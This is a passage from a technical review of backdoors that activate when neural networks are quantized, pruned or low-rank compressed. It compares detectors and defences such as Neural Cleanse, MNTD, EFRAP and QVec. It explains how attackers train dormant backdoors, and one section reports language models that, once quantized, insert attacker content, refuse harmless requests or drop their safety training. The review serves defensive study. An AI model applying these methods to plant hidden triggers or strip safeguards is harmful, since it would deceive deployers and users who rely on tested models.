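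STRIP has the same problem. In the study, STRIP flags a network if more than 5% of held-out images have an entropy below the 5th percentile for clean images. By definition, about 5% of clean images fall below that percentile, whether or not the network has a backdoor. If the same images were used both to set the percentile and to test the network, the share could never exceed 5%, and STRIP could never flag anything. A fair test would have to include triggered images. The study's code may have added some, but the published protocol does not mention them.

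A fault in the test would also explain why STRIP did so badly against a plain white square, the kind of trigger it had handled well in the original experiments.

The study also used fine-pruning as a detector, flagging a network if more than 0.1% of its neurons were dormant on clean images (five or more in a ResNet-18 with about 4,800 neurons). Dormant neurons are weak evidence of a backdoor, because many of them do not respond to triggers either. The study did not remove neurons and measure how far ASR fell, so its negative results do not show whether fine-pruning would repair these networks, quantized or not.

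### Four bits

After INT4 quantization, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor on GTSRB but not on CIFAR-10. The quantized GTSRB network was almost as accurate as the original, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.8% to 52.7%.

In the CIFAR-10 case the search evidently did receive gradients, since it returned different norms for different classes. The norm for class 0 was 222.9, close to its full-precision value, but the median had fallen to 246.1 and the MAD had risen to 33.9, so its index was only about 0.5. Class 2 had a smaller norm, 189.5, although it was not the attacker's target.

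Pandey and Ye suggest that 4-bit rounding disrupted what this network had learned, including the pattern that Neural Cleanse relies on. This seems plausible because once a network misclassifies nearly half of all ordinary images, smaller changes may be enough to push images into clean classes too, so the target class no longer stands out. Pandey and Ye take the difference between the datasets as a warning that a defence that works on one may not work on another. But the results may equally differ because one network still worked and the other was damaged. Few customers would deploy a classifier that had lost 38 points of accuracy, and better rounding methods might avoid much of the loss.

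GTSRB at INT4 is therefore the only test in which the quantized network was usable, quantization had affected most of its weights, and the search had gradients. Neural Cleanse passed this test. One success is weak evidence, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the headline result.

### Restoring the gradient

For a network with only its weights quantized, the defender can restore the gradient by converting each stored integer back to a floating-point number. The converted weights are still rounded, but the device uses the same rounded values, so the defender does not need the originals. The converted network has the same backdoor as the integer one and runs in ordinary software. The INT4 simulation used much the same approach.

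Static quantization also rounds the activations. If they are rounded to the nearest 0.1, an activation of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and it still becomes 0.3 when a change to the image raises it to 0.341. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the image is also zero.

The straight-through estimator replaces that derivative. On the way forward, the network rounds each activation a to its quantized value q(a) as usual. On the way back, the search uses

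dq/da ≈ 1 if a is within the range of the grid, and 0 otherwise

The slope of 1 is right on average, though wrong at any single point. Raising the activation from 0.34 to 0.44 raises the output from 0.3 to 0.4, so both rise by the same amount over a whole step. The estimate should be good at 8 bits, where the steps are small. It is likely to get worse with fewer bits, because the search follows a smooth slope while the real network's output changes in large jumps.

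Defenders could adapt existing tools for quantization-aware training, which prepares a network for rounding while it is still learning. PyTorch provides modules for this that round and clip values as an 8-bit network would but do all the arithmetic in floating point. A defender could load the stored weights and quantization step sizes into such a network, search for triggers there, and then test the best candidates on the real integer network. That test needs only the integer network's predictions and would reveal any trigger that works only in the simulation.

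The closest test of this remedy supports it. In *TRGE*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that quantization hardly weakens backdoors but makes trigger reconstruction fail, which they attribute to rounding blocking the gradient. Their method uses an estimated gradient instead, and they report that it detects backdoors in quantized models effectively in tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The paper is only five pages long, and independent tests would be useful, particularly with faint triggers and with clean quantized networks for comparison.

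DeBackdoor avoids the problem altogether, since it searches without gradients.

### Other studies of quantized networks

An earlier experiment contradicts the claim that Neural Cleanse cannot work at INT8. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* tested the defence on nine networks quantized with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and small devices. The backdoors were compression-activated, but after quantization they worked like ordinary ones, with an ASR of at least 98.79%. The trigger was a 6 × 6 pixel square. The table gives the anomaly index of each INT8 network.

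| Dataset | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.72 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.21 | 3.11 | 0.91 |
| GTSRB | 1.01 | 3.25 | 1.09 |

Neural Cleanse flagged four of the nine models. Two of those were ResNet-18s, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on GTSRB, the combinations on which Pandey and Ye report complete failure. The larger trigger does not easily explain the difference, because Neural Cleanse detected the smaller one at full precision.

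The software may explain why Neural Cleanse worked on quantized networks. To speed up their work, the researchers built an emulator that reproduces integer arithmetic with floating-point numbers, so that 5.3 becomes 5.0 instead of the integer 5. Running Neural Cleanse on such an emulator would avoid the limits of integer software, though the search would still need a way to handle the rounding. Neural Cleanse also flagged most of the quantized networks in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*.

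Quantization may still have made Neural Cleanse less effective. For digits and traffic signs, the TensorFlow Lite study also reports Neural Cleanse's anomaly index for the full-precision networks while their backdoors were active. Neural Cleanse flagged four of those six networks, but only two of the same four after quantization. On traffic signs, the index for a VGG16 fell from 3.23 to 1.01, while the index for a ResNet-18 was almost unchanged (3.21 to 3.25). With so few networks and such uneven results, chance could account for much of the drop. Neural Cleanse was also unreliable before quantization. It missed two of the six backdoors, and in one network it did flag, it named three clean classes along with the true target.

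Two other detectors, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) and MNTD, failed on the INT8 networks. ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether any of them pushes the prediction towards one class. MNTD is the meta-classifier that learns from the outputs of example networks. The study's explanation for MNTD's failure is that it learned from continuous class scores, while an INT8 network returns whole numbers from −128 to 127. If that is the reason, the defender could restore the scale by multiplying the integers by their quantization step, or could train the meta-classifier on quantized example networks. Nobody seems to have checked whether either change makes MNTD work.

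Pandey and Ye describe a later paper by the same research group, *Towards Robustness Evaluation of Backdoor Defense on Quantized Deep Learning Models* (Hua Ma and colleagues, 2024), as a preliminary evaluation of four defences that performed worse under quantization. Pandey and Ye do not name the defences or give figures, so their summary supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

*Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021) considers customers who download networks that someone else has quantized. Its attack, QUASI, leaves the full-precision network harmless but succeeds almost 100% of the time after normal quantization. The paper warns that there is "almost no working algorithm" for checking a quantized network, and says that deploying one from a third party is highly risky.

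All three studies report that a backdoor can work almost perfectly in a quantized network and that defences designed for full precision do not reliably detect it. They give different impressions of how much a defender can do. The 2021 warning was reasonable when no one had adapted trigger reconstruction to quantized networks, but *TRGE* has since done so. A customer who receives only an INT8 file can still convert its weights to floating point, simulate the rounding of activations and search for a trigger. This search has the usual weaknesses of Neural Cleanse, including difficulty with faint triggers and all-to-all attacks.

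## Backdoors that compression switches on

A compression-activated backdoor does not work until someone compresses the network. The defender has the full-precision version and can run every tool on it, unlike with the integer files just discussed, but the tests still find nothing because the backdoor is not yet active.

### How a small change can activate a backdoor

Suppose a neuron has three inputs that are 1 when the trigger is in the picture and 0 otherwise. Each input has a weight of 0.16, and the network predicts the attacker's target class only if the neuron's weighted sum exceeds 0.5. With the trigger present, the sum is 0.48, so the prediction stays correct. If the customer then rounds the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.2, each 0.16 becomes 0.2 and the sum becomes 0.60, so the network predicts the target class. Without the trigger, the sum is 0 before and after rounding, so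 clean accuracy does not change.

Each rounding error is only 0.04, but all three have the same sign, so they add up. In an ordinary network, some weights round up and others down, and the errors mostly cancel. Errors that add up explain how 8-bit quantization can activate a backdoor although it barely changes any single weight. A neuron in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has 4,608 incoming weights. With the 8-bit step of 0.0055 from the earlier example and inputs of 1, random rounding errors would typically shift the neuron's sum by about 0.1. If every weight rounded up by half a step, the sum would shift by almost 13. An attacker cannot produce a shift that large, because the same weights also have to classify ordinary images, but a small fraction of it may be enough to activate the backdoor.

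Pruning can have the same effect. If the three weights are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.15, the sum with the trigger is 0.45. Pruning the smallest weight raises the sum to 0.60, because that weight was suppressing the backdoor.

Attackers find suitable weights by training with a two-part objective. One part penalises the full-size network for responding to the trigger, and the other penalises the compressed version for not responding to it. Both also penalise errors on clean images. For quantization, attackers estimate the gradients with the straight-through estimator.

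The first part of the objective makes the backdoor hard to find in the full-size network. The attacker has trained that network to classify triggered images correctly, so even a tester who knew the trigger would see nothing wrong.

### Results on three architectures

Tian and colleagues tested such attacks on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, using CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The trigger was a white square. For each combination, they trained five networks with different target classes. They quantized every layer to 8 bits with PyTorch's static method, unlike Pandey and Ye, whose dynamic method probably converted only the final layer. They pruned the networks with an automated tool that removes whole filters, set to an overall rate of 30%.

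The standard version of the attack uses the objective above. The distilled version also trains the full-size network to reproduce a clean network's class probabilities, so that it resembles a clean network in more than its predicted labels. The table gives results for the distilled version, in per cent. The ASR columns show the mean and standard deviation over the five networks.

| Dataset and network | Triggered images classified correctly before quantization | ASR after 8-bit quantization | ASR after pruning |
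|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.7 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 89.5 ± 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.4 | 80.0 ± 37.2 | 96.8 ± 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 91.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 91.0 ± 8.9 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.2 | 88.1 ± 19.8 | 92.8 ± 6.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.6 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.4 ± 0.3 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet-V2 | 97.8 | 73.9 ± 31.9 | 99.2 ± 0.2 |

Quantization reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Pruning reduced it by at most 2.3 points, except for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which lost about 4. A customer who checked only accuracy would probably accept all of these networks.

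The large standard deviations suggest that the quantization attack either works or fails outright. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, four networks with an ASR of 98.6% and one with 5.6% would produce exactly the reported mean of 80.0 and deviation of 37.2. The individual results may have been different, but an average of 80% doesn't imply that each backdoor works four times out of five. An attacker can compress each network before publishing it and discard those whose backdoor fails.

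The attacker does not control how the customer compresses the network. When Tian and colleagues calibrated the quantized networks with photographs of house numbers instead of training images, the average ASR for VGG-16 on GTSRB fell from 88.1% to 56.5%. The other averages stayed above 67%. They also trained networks with backdoors meant to switch on at any pruning rate between 30% and 50%. ASR was above 89% throughout that range, except for VGG-16 on GTSRB, where it was 65% at the lowest rate.

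### The same detectors before and after compression

Tian and colleagues first tested two detectors, Neural Cleanse and the meta-classifier MNTD, on ordinary backdoors in full-size networks. Neural Cleanse had an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00. MNTD's was between 0.81 and 0.99, except on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, where it did not train properly and reached only 0.60.

Neural Cleanse and MNTD both did much worse on full-size networks with compression-activated backdoors. The 36 settings covered both versions of the attack, the six networks, and backdoors designed for quantization, a known pruning rate or a range of rates. Neural Cleanse had an AUC below 0.8 in 34 of them. MNTD did worse than on ordinary backdoors in every setting except those with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Against the standard attack on GTSRB, its AUC was between 0.01 and 0.36, so it usually scored clean networks as more suspicious than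 backdoored ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the training for compression rather than the backdoor.

They then compressed the networks and ran the detectors again. The table compares the AUC before and after compression for the distilled attack on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor and network | MNTD, full size | MNTD, compressed | Neural Cleanse, full size | Neural Cleanse, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
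| Known pruning rate, VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Known pruning rate, ResNet-18 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Known pruning rate, MobileNet-V2 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Range of pruning rates, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Range of pruning rates, ResNet-18 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Range of pruning rates, MobileNet-V2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Quantization, VGG-16 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.48 | not tested |
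| Quantization, ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Quantization, MobileNet-V2 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | not tested |

After compression, MNTD had an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine settings, and Neural Cleanse had an AUC of at least 0.78 in five of six. Because the same detectors found the backdoor once it was active, this is strong evidence that they failed on the full-size networks because it was inactive. In the five settings where Neural Cleanse worked, it also identified the right class, since its AUC was the same when a detection counted only if it named the true target class. Before pruning, that stricter AUC was at most 0.28 for the same networks.

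VGG-16 with a backdoor for a range of pruning rates is the exception in both columns. It is unclear why Neural Cleanse did so badly there, when its AUC for ordinary backdoors in VGG-16 was 0.90. However, each AUC for the full-size networks was calculated from only five backdoored networks and ten clean ones, so a few unusual networks could change it considerably.

Tian and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on the quantized networks because rounding blocks its gradient, so their comparison for quantization uses only MNTD. MNTD succeeded on these networks but failed on the TensorFlow Lite networks, which return whole numbers. PyTorch's quantized networks usually convert their final scores back to floating point, which could explain the difference.

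### Eight bits and four bits

*Qu-ANTI-zation* examines how the number of bits affects the attack. The backdoor is designed to stay inactive at 32 bits and activate at any of several lower precisions. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Its last two columns compare the backdoored network's clean accuracy at 4 bits with that of a network trained without a backdoor and quantized in the same way.

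| Network | ASR, 32 bits | ASR, 8 bits | ASR, 4 bits | Clean accuracy, attacked | Clean accuracy, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 96.2 | 81.6 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 88.6 | 84.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 79.8 | 66.8 |

The starting values of 9.2% and 11.3% probably indicate no backdoor, because the study seems to count triggered images that already belong to the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, two of the three networks started at 0.4%, which fits this explanation. The VGG16 network, however, had an ASR of 29.3% at 32 bits, so its backdoor was already partly active, and 8-bit rounding hardly strengthened it.

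At 4 bits, the attacked networks were 4 to 13 points more accurate than the honest ones. The attacker had trained them with quantization in mind, while the honest networks were trained without it. A customer who compared the accuracy of several downloaded networks after 4-bit quantization might therefore choose the backdoored one.

Ordinary backdoors do not always survive such coarse rounding. In the same experiments, 4-bit quantization reduced the ASR of an ordinary backdoor in a ResNet-18 from 98.3% to 34.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.4% to 4.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. An attacker who expects the customer to use 4 bits therefore has another reason, besides evading tests, to design the backdoor for quantization.

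The study also used quantization to cause damage without a trigger. After 8-bit quantization, one ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing. Another's accuracy fell to zero on one class but stayed at about 92% on the rest. Checking overall accuracy would catch the first network, and checking each class would catch the second. A triggered backdoor needs a dedicated detector. The study tested only one, Activation Clustering, which was ineffective, and left Neural Cleanse to later work.

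### Backdoors for mobile toolkits

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* reports more consistent attacks. The ASR on nine networks was between 0.2% and 1.1% at full precision and close to 100% after quantization with TensorFlow Lite. Training for both parts of the objective at once had given unstable results, so the researchers first gave the network an ordinary backdoor, then removed it from the full-precision version without changing the rounded weights.

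Quantization can switch on a backdoor because many different full-precision networks round to the same quantized network. Some of these full-precision networks do not respond to the trigger, even though the quantized network does.

Neural Cleanse gave eight of the nine full-precision networks with inactive backdoors an anomaly index below 2. The ninth, a digit classifier, had an index of 56.9, but Neural Cleanse flagged the digits 8 and 4 instead of the target, 0. STRIP could not separate triggered from clean images at full precision because their entropies overlapped. After quantization, STRIP could separate them, and Neural Cleanse caught some of the backdoors.

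The attack also worked with PyTorch Mobile. Quantizing a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 raised ASR from 0.7% to 99.5% with the settings for both desktop and phone processors. Neural Cleanse and STRIP missed the backdoor at full precision but detected it after quantization. This is further evidence against the claim that 8-bit storage by itself defeats Neural Cleanse.

Testing the quantized network helps only if the detector can find the same kind of backdoor in a full-precision network. The TensorFlow Lite study also built a backdoor whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. Quantization raised its ASR from 0.6% to 97.5%, yet Neural Cleanse, STRIP, ABS and MNTD all missed it in the quantized network. The Neural Cleanse anomaly index was 0.96 for that network and 0.97 when the backdoor was active at full precision, so quantization did not hide the backdoor from Neural Cleanse. STRIP's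 original experiments had already shown that it is weak against such triggers.

The study gives several reasons why customers may still prefer to inspect the full-precision network. Most detectors expect that format, and integer models run very slowly on desktop computers. A customer may also need a different quantized version for each type of device, and inspecting one original takes less work than inspecting every version. These are good reasons to start with the original, but the results above show that inspecting it cannot replace inspecting the versions that the customer deploys. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changing the toolkit's implementation would not prevent the attack, which exploits post-training quantization in general.

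### Attackers who do not train the network

In all these experiments, the attacker trains the network that the customer downloads. Weaker attackers may also succeed, so a company that trains its own networks is not necessarily safe.

An attacker could plant such a backdoor through federated learning, in which many participants train a shared network on their own data and send updates to a central server. *Qu-ANTI-zation* simulated 100 participants, five of them malicious. After these five had sent malicious updates for 350 rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 20% to 81% when the shared network was quantized to 4 bits, but stayed below 20% at full precision.

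*Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who controls only some of the training data and knows nothing about the victim's network. The attacker trains a generator of trigger patterns together with a substitute network, and the victim then trains on the poisoned data. Huynh and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet10, and also tested it against current defences. If the attack works as intended, a victim could train its own network, test it at full precision, and still activate a backdoor by quantizing the network.

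### How small a weight change is enough?

Each of these attacks works only if compression changes the weights enough, so a defender might hope to prove that a given change is too small to activate the backdoor. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest change that could be enough.

The smallest weight change that shifts a single neuron's sum by a given amount equals that amount divided by the length of the neuron's input vector. In the example at the start of this section, the sum has to rise by 0.02, from 0.48 to 0.50. The three inputs are all 1, so their vector has length √3 and the smallest sufficient change is 0.02/√3, or about 0.012. Rounding changes each weight by 0.04, which gives a combined change of length 0.04 × √3, or about 0.069, six times the smallest sufficient change.

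For a whole network, Evans and Tanner prove a more general but less precise bound. A weight change can alter the predicted class only if

γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δθ‖

The margin γ is the correct class's score minus the next highest score, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. The size of the weight change, ‖Δθ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the prediction cannot change.

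One test of the bound used a single image and a ResNet-18 with a pruning-activated backdoor. The bound guarantees that the prediction won't change as long as the right-hand side is below the margin, which was 2.55 in this test. After 10% of the weights were removed, the right-hand side was 1.61, so the prediction was safe. At 11% it was 5.40, and the guarantee no longer held. The prediction didn't change until 17%, when the right-hand side had reached 72.87, almost 29 times the margin, so the bound is very cautious.

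The bound would also be hard for a defender to use. Evans and Tanner estimate L from the network's response to tiny weight changes, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. The bound also applies to one input at a time, so to rule out a backdoor, the defender would need the margins of triggered images, which can't be computed without the trigger.

Evans and Tanner also show that low-rank compression can activate a backdoor. This method replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner matrices, which keeps the strongest patterns in the weights and discards the weakest. The number of patterns kept is the rank. On CIFAR-10, reducing the rank of the final layer from 10 to 8 raised average ASR from about 10%, the level of chance, to between 96% and 98% on three architectures, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. However, the final layer holds only a tiny share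 of a ResNet-18's weights, so an engineer would have little reason to compress it this way. Customers are much more likely to use quantization or pruning.

### Language models

Compression can also activate unwanted behaviour in language models, often without any trigger in the input. According to *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with models that, once quantized, inserted attacker-chosen content, refused harmless requests or wrote insecure code. Later attacks include Q-Misalign, in which quantizing a model removes its safety training, and ACL, which covers more behaviours and quantization methods.

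Seo and colleagues reproduced these three attacks on four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each. The table gives the range of success rates for each behaviour across the twelve combinations of attack and model.

| Behaviour | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts the attacker's chosen content | 0–0.7% | 16–99% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0–3.3% | 11–100% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 0–15% | 78–92% |

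The attacks were most consistent at removing safeguards. The missing safeguards should also be relatively easy to discover without searching for a trigger, since a tester who sends harmful requests to the quantized model would get compliant answers most of the time. Inserted content can be harder to notice if it appears in only 16% of answers and the tester does not know what to look for.

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* describes a similar attack for pruning. Evans and Tanner combined pruning with a trigger word in Phi-2, a small language model trained to answer questions about a text. Removing 20% of the weights raised ASR from 32.0% to 99.3%. But the backdoor was already partly active before pruning, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.0% to 64.5%. An ordinary backdoored version of the same model lost only 2.5 points at this pruning level, so a customer who compared accuracy before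 and after pruning would have reason to be suspicious. With low-rank compression, ASR rose from 45.5% to 86.0%. Both attacks are much less stealthy than those on image classifiers.

Distillation gives the attacker no rounding errors or pruned weights to exploit, because the small network starts with its own weights and learns from the large network's predictions. The attacker would have to influence it through the class probabilities that the large network assigns to the training images, which normally contain no trigger. A dormant backdoor that passed through these probabilities would be hard to find in the large network, for the same reason as the backdoors above. But the small network would be an ordinary floating-point model, so defenders could run trigger searches on it without restoring a gradient.

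## Defences designed for quantization-activated backdoors

A quantization-activated backdoor works only if many rounding errors add up as the attacker planned. A defender who has the full-precision network can disrupt this by changing how some weights round, without knowing the trigger or even whether the network has a backdoor.

In the earlier example, rounding three weights of 0.16 up to 0.2 pushed a neuron's sum past the 0.5 needed for the attacker's class. If the defender rounds one of the three weights down to 0 instead, the sum is 0.40 and the backdoor stays inactive.

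Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, turned this idea into a defence, EFRAP (Error-guided Flipped Rounding with Activation Preservation).

### Choosing which weights to flip

Under nearest rounding, a weight of 3.4 steps becomes 3, with an error of 0.4 of a step. Flipping it to 4 raises the error only to 0.6. A weight of 3.1 steps also becomes 3, with an error of 0.1, but flipping it to 4 raises the error to 0.9. Flipping therefore adds the least error to weights that already have large rounding errors. These weights are also the most useful to an attacker, because a larger error changes the neuron's sum more.

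Li and colleagues first tried flipping alone on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with PQBackdoor, the attack from *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*. Flipping the 10% of weights with the largest errors brought ASR close to zero at both 8 and 4 bits, and worked better than flipping those with the smallest errors. The results fluctuated much more at 4 bits, where clean accuracy could fall severely.

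EFRAP therefore also tries to keep each layer's output on clean images close to its full-precision output. Suppose two weights are each 3.4 quantization steps and both inputs are 1. The exact sum is 6.8, but nearest rounding gives 6. Flipping one weight's rounding from 3 to 4 gives 7, which is closer. So some flips can both disrupt the backdoor and improve accuracy.

The method works through the network layer by layer:

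1. For each weight, record its nearest rounding, its rounding error e and the opposite rounding direction.
2. Give each weight a variable c between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up). It starts at the fractional part of the weight, so 0.4 for a weight of 3.4 steps.
3. Run clean images through the layer and adjust the variables to minimise the objective below.
4. Round up every weight whose c is above 0.5, and round down the rest.

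The objective for a layer with weights W and input x is

Σ e × D(c, opposite direction) + Σ (Wx − Q(W)x)² + Σ (1 − 4(c − ½)²)

D measures how far c is from the opposite of nearest rounding, so the first sum encourages flips, most strongly for weights with large errors. The second sum penalises changes to the layer's output. The third pushes each c towards 0 or 1, because it is zero at those values and highest at 0.5.

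At 4 bits, flipping without the other two terms reduced ASR from 96.74% to 5.73%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.31% to 51.47%. With all three terms, accuracy was 85.16% and ASR was 2.33%. Preserving the outputs is necessary at this precision. The emphasis on large errors seems less important, since in an 8-bit test the ASR after EFRAP was 2.38% with it and 2.99% without it.

The tests of EFRAP's components do not include output matching without the term that encourages flips. Some quantization methods already choose rounding directions that preserve layer outputs, purely to improve accuracy. If those methods also removed the backdoor, many customers could get the protection without a dedicated defence.

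### EFRAP against standard repair methods

Li and colleagues compared EFRAP with repair methods that retrain or prune a network. The table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 8-bit quantization.

| Defence | Attack by Tian and colleagues | Qu-ANTI-zation | PQBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.59 / 99.87 | 91.72 / 99.16 | 85.16 / 99.11 |
| Plain retraining | 90.59 / 1.72 | 93.86 / 3.09 | 85.29 / 98.97 |
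| Fine-pruning | 89.20 / 99.86 | 91.21 / 99.08 | 86.00 / 92.60 |
| NAD | 90.82 / 0.68 | 93.71 / 2.67 | 39.74 / 6.57 |
| i-BAU | 90.77 / 1.42 | 92.62 / 0.45 | 83.48 / 37.30 |
| EFRAP | 91.52 / 1.13 | 93.27 / 0.99 | 86.52 / 2.38 |

EFRAP did about as well as the best alternatives against Qu-ANTI-zation and the attack by Tian and colleagues, and much better against PQBackdoor. The ASR after EFRAP never exceeded 4.25% at either precision on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet. EFRAP used 1% of the clean data, without labels, while the repair methods had 5%, with labels. It took about seven minutes to quantize a ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet on one graphics card.

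The comparison does not show how well the repair methods work on an active backdoor. Because a quantized network does not pass gradients back, Li and colleagues applied these methods to the full-precision network and quantized it afterwards. The backdoor was dormant during the repair, so fine-pruning could not be expected to identify its neurons. It would be fairer to test the methods on a floating-point simulation of the quantized network, using estimated gradients.

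Fine-pruning's result is odd because the method includes retraining on the same 5% of the data, yet it left an ASR of 99.86%, compared with 1.72% for plain retraining. Plain retraining updated every layer, and fine-pruning may have updated fewer, which could explain the difference, but the description doesn't specify.

EFRAP gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary quantization in all twelve settings. Li and colleagues suggest that removing the backdoor frees capacity for the ordinary task. But matching layer outputs can also improve the accuracy of networks without a backdoor, so the gain may come from better rounding.

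The PQBackdoor result in the table slightly overstates how well EFRAP works, because that network was not very accurate. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original study's accuracy with its training settings, so they also trained a network for longer, which reached 93.02% at full precision. At 8 bits, EFRAP reduced its ASR from 97.43% to 7.28% and its clean accuracy from 92.49% to 90.49%. At 4 bits, ASR fell to 0.64% with no loss of accuracy. The 8-bit result is still good, but EFRAP was less effective on this more accurate network, which a customer would be more likely to choose.

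EFRAP was also tested against an attacker who knew about it and trained the backdoor to work both under nearest rounding and when every weight rounds the other way. With every weight's rounding reversed, ASR was 98.57%. EFRAP still reduced it to 1.74%, probably because it reverses the rounding of only some weights, which the attacker had not trained for. An attacker who ran EFRAP during training, with images similar to the defender's, would be a harder test.

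### Adding noise or retraining

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* recommends a simpler way to disturb the rounding. Before quantizing the full-precision network, the defender adds a small random number (Gaussian noise) to each weight. The noise pushes some weights across the midpoint between two grid points, so they round the other way.

The number of weights that cross a rounding midpoint depends on the size of the noise relative to the step. A weight of 3.4 steps, for example, has to rise by a tenth of a step to reach the midpoint at 3.5. With the 8-bit step of 0.0055 from the earlier example, that distance is 0.00055, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives the weight about a 29% chance of crossing. With the 4-bit step of 0.1, the distance is ten standard deviations of the same noise, and the weight practically never crosses.

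Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, tested three noise levels on image classifiers. The attacks were Qu-ANTI-zation and an adaptation of Egashira and colleagues' 2024 attack on language models. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Egashira attack, 8 bits | Egashira attack, 4 bits | Qu-ANTI-zation, 8 bits | Qu-ANTI-zation, 4 bits |
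|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97.49 | 97.47 | 98.24 | 97.52 |
| 0.0001 | 7.92 | 93.46 | 98.18 | 97.16 |
| 0.001 | 6.77 | 31.37 | 65.32 | 96.56 |
| 0.01 | 43.07 | 67.73 | 25.61 | 97.33 |

Noise worked well in only one column, and no level worked against Qu-ANTI-zation at 4 bits. The highest level also lowered clean accuracy by about 5 to 8 points in three of the four columns. More noise does not always lower ASR, so a defender cannot just choose the highest level that keeps accuracy acceptable. The best level differs between attacks, and a defender without the trigger cannot measure ASR to find it.

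Retraining the full-precision network on clean data also moves the weights. Qu-ANTI-zation (2021) found that retraining was the only countermeasure that worked consistently, but it was testing its own attack. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, retraining reduced ASR below 9% in seven of twelve settings and left it above 94% in the other five. Those five included all four PQBackdoor settings. One plausible reason for these failures is that plain retraining produces very small gradients, as Zhu and colleagues found, which may move the weights too little to change how most of them round.

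### Subtracting the quantization shift

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* presents QVec, a defence that treats the change that quantization makes to a network's weights as a direction from harmless to harmful behaviour. QVec borrows from task arithmetic, in which researchers compute a "task vector" by subtracting a network's weights before training on a task from its weights afterwards. Adding this vector to a network's weights can strengthen the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it can weaken that behaviour.

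If W is the full-precision weights and Q(W) the quantized ones, the shift is δ = Q(W) − W. QVec moves the weights a little in the opposite direction,

W′ = W − αδ

and then quantizes W′. Suppose α is 0.3. A weight of 3.4 steps rounds to 3, so its shift is −0.4. QVec moves it to 3.52, which rounds to 4. A weight of 3.3 steps moves to 3.39 and still rounds to 3.

QVec is closely related to EFRAP. With ordinary nearest rounding, it does much the same as the first experiment with EFRAP, flipping the weights with the largest rounding errors without trying to preserve layer outputs. If the step stays the same, a weight flips whenever its rounding error is above 0.5/(1 + α) of a step. For an α of 0.3, the threshold is about 0.38 of a step, which flips roughly 23% of the weights if their errors are evenly spread. Yang and colleagues present QVec more broadly, as a weight correction that does not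 depend on a particular quantization method.

This also explains the result of a control that randomly rearranged the shifts within each layer of a language model. The overall size of the correction stayed the same, but each weight received another weight's shift. The best α was then about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the true shifts. A rearranged shift may push a weight towards its original grid point, so flipping enough of the right weights takes a larger correction.

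QVec tries several values of α and keeps those that preserve more than a set share of the original clean accuracy, such as 95%. The table compares QVec with EFRAP at 4 bits, using that 95% limit. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent.

| Network, dataset and attack | No defence | EFRAP | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, Egashira | 58.83 / 96.60 | 56.85 / 2.32 | 56.95 / 10.03 |
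| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, Qu-ANTI-zation | 58.35 / 99.01 | 58.76 / 2.85 | 55.06 / 1.30 |
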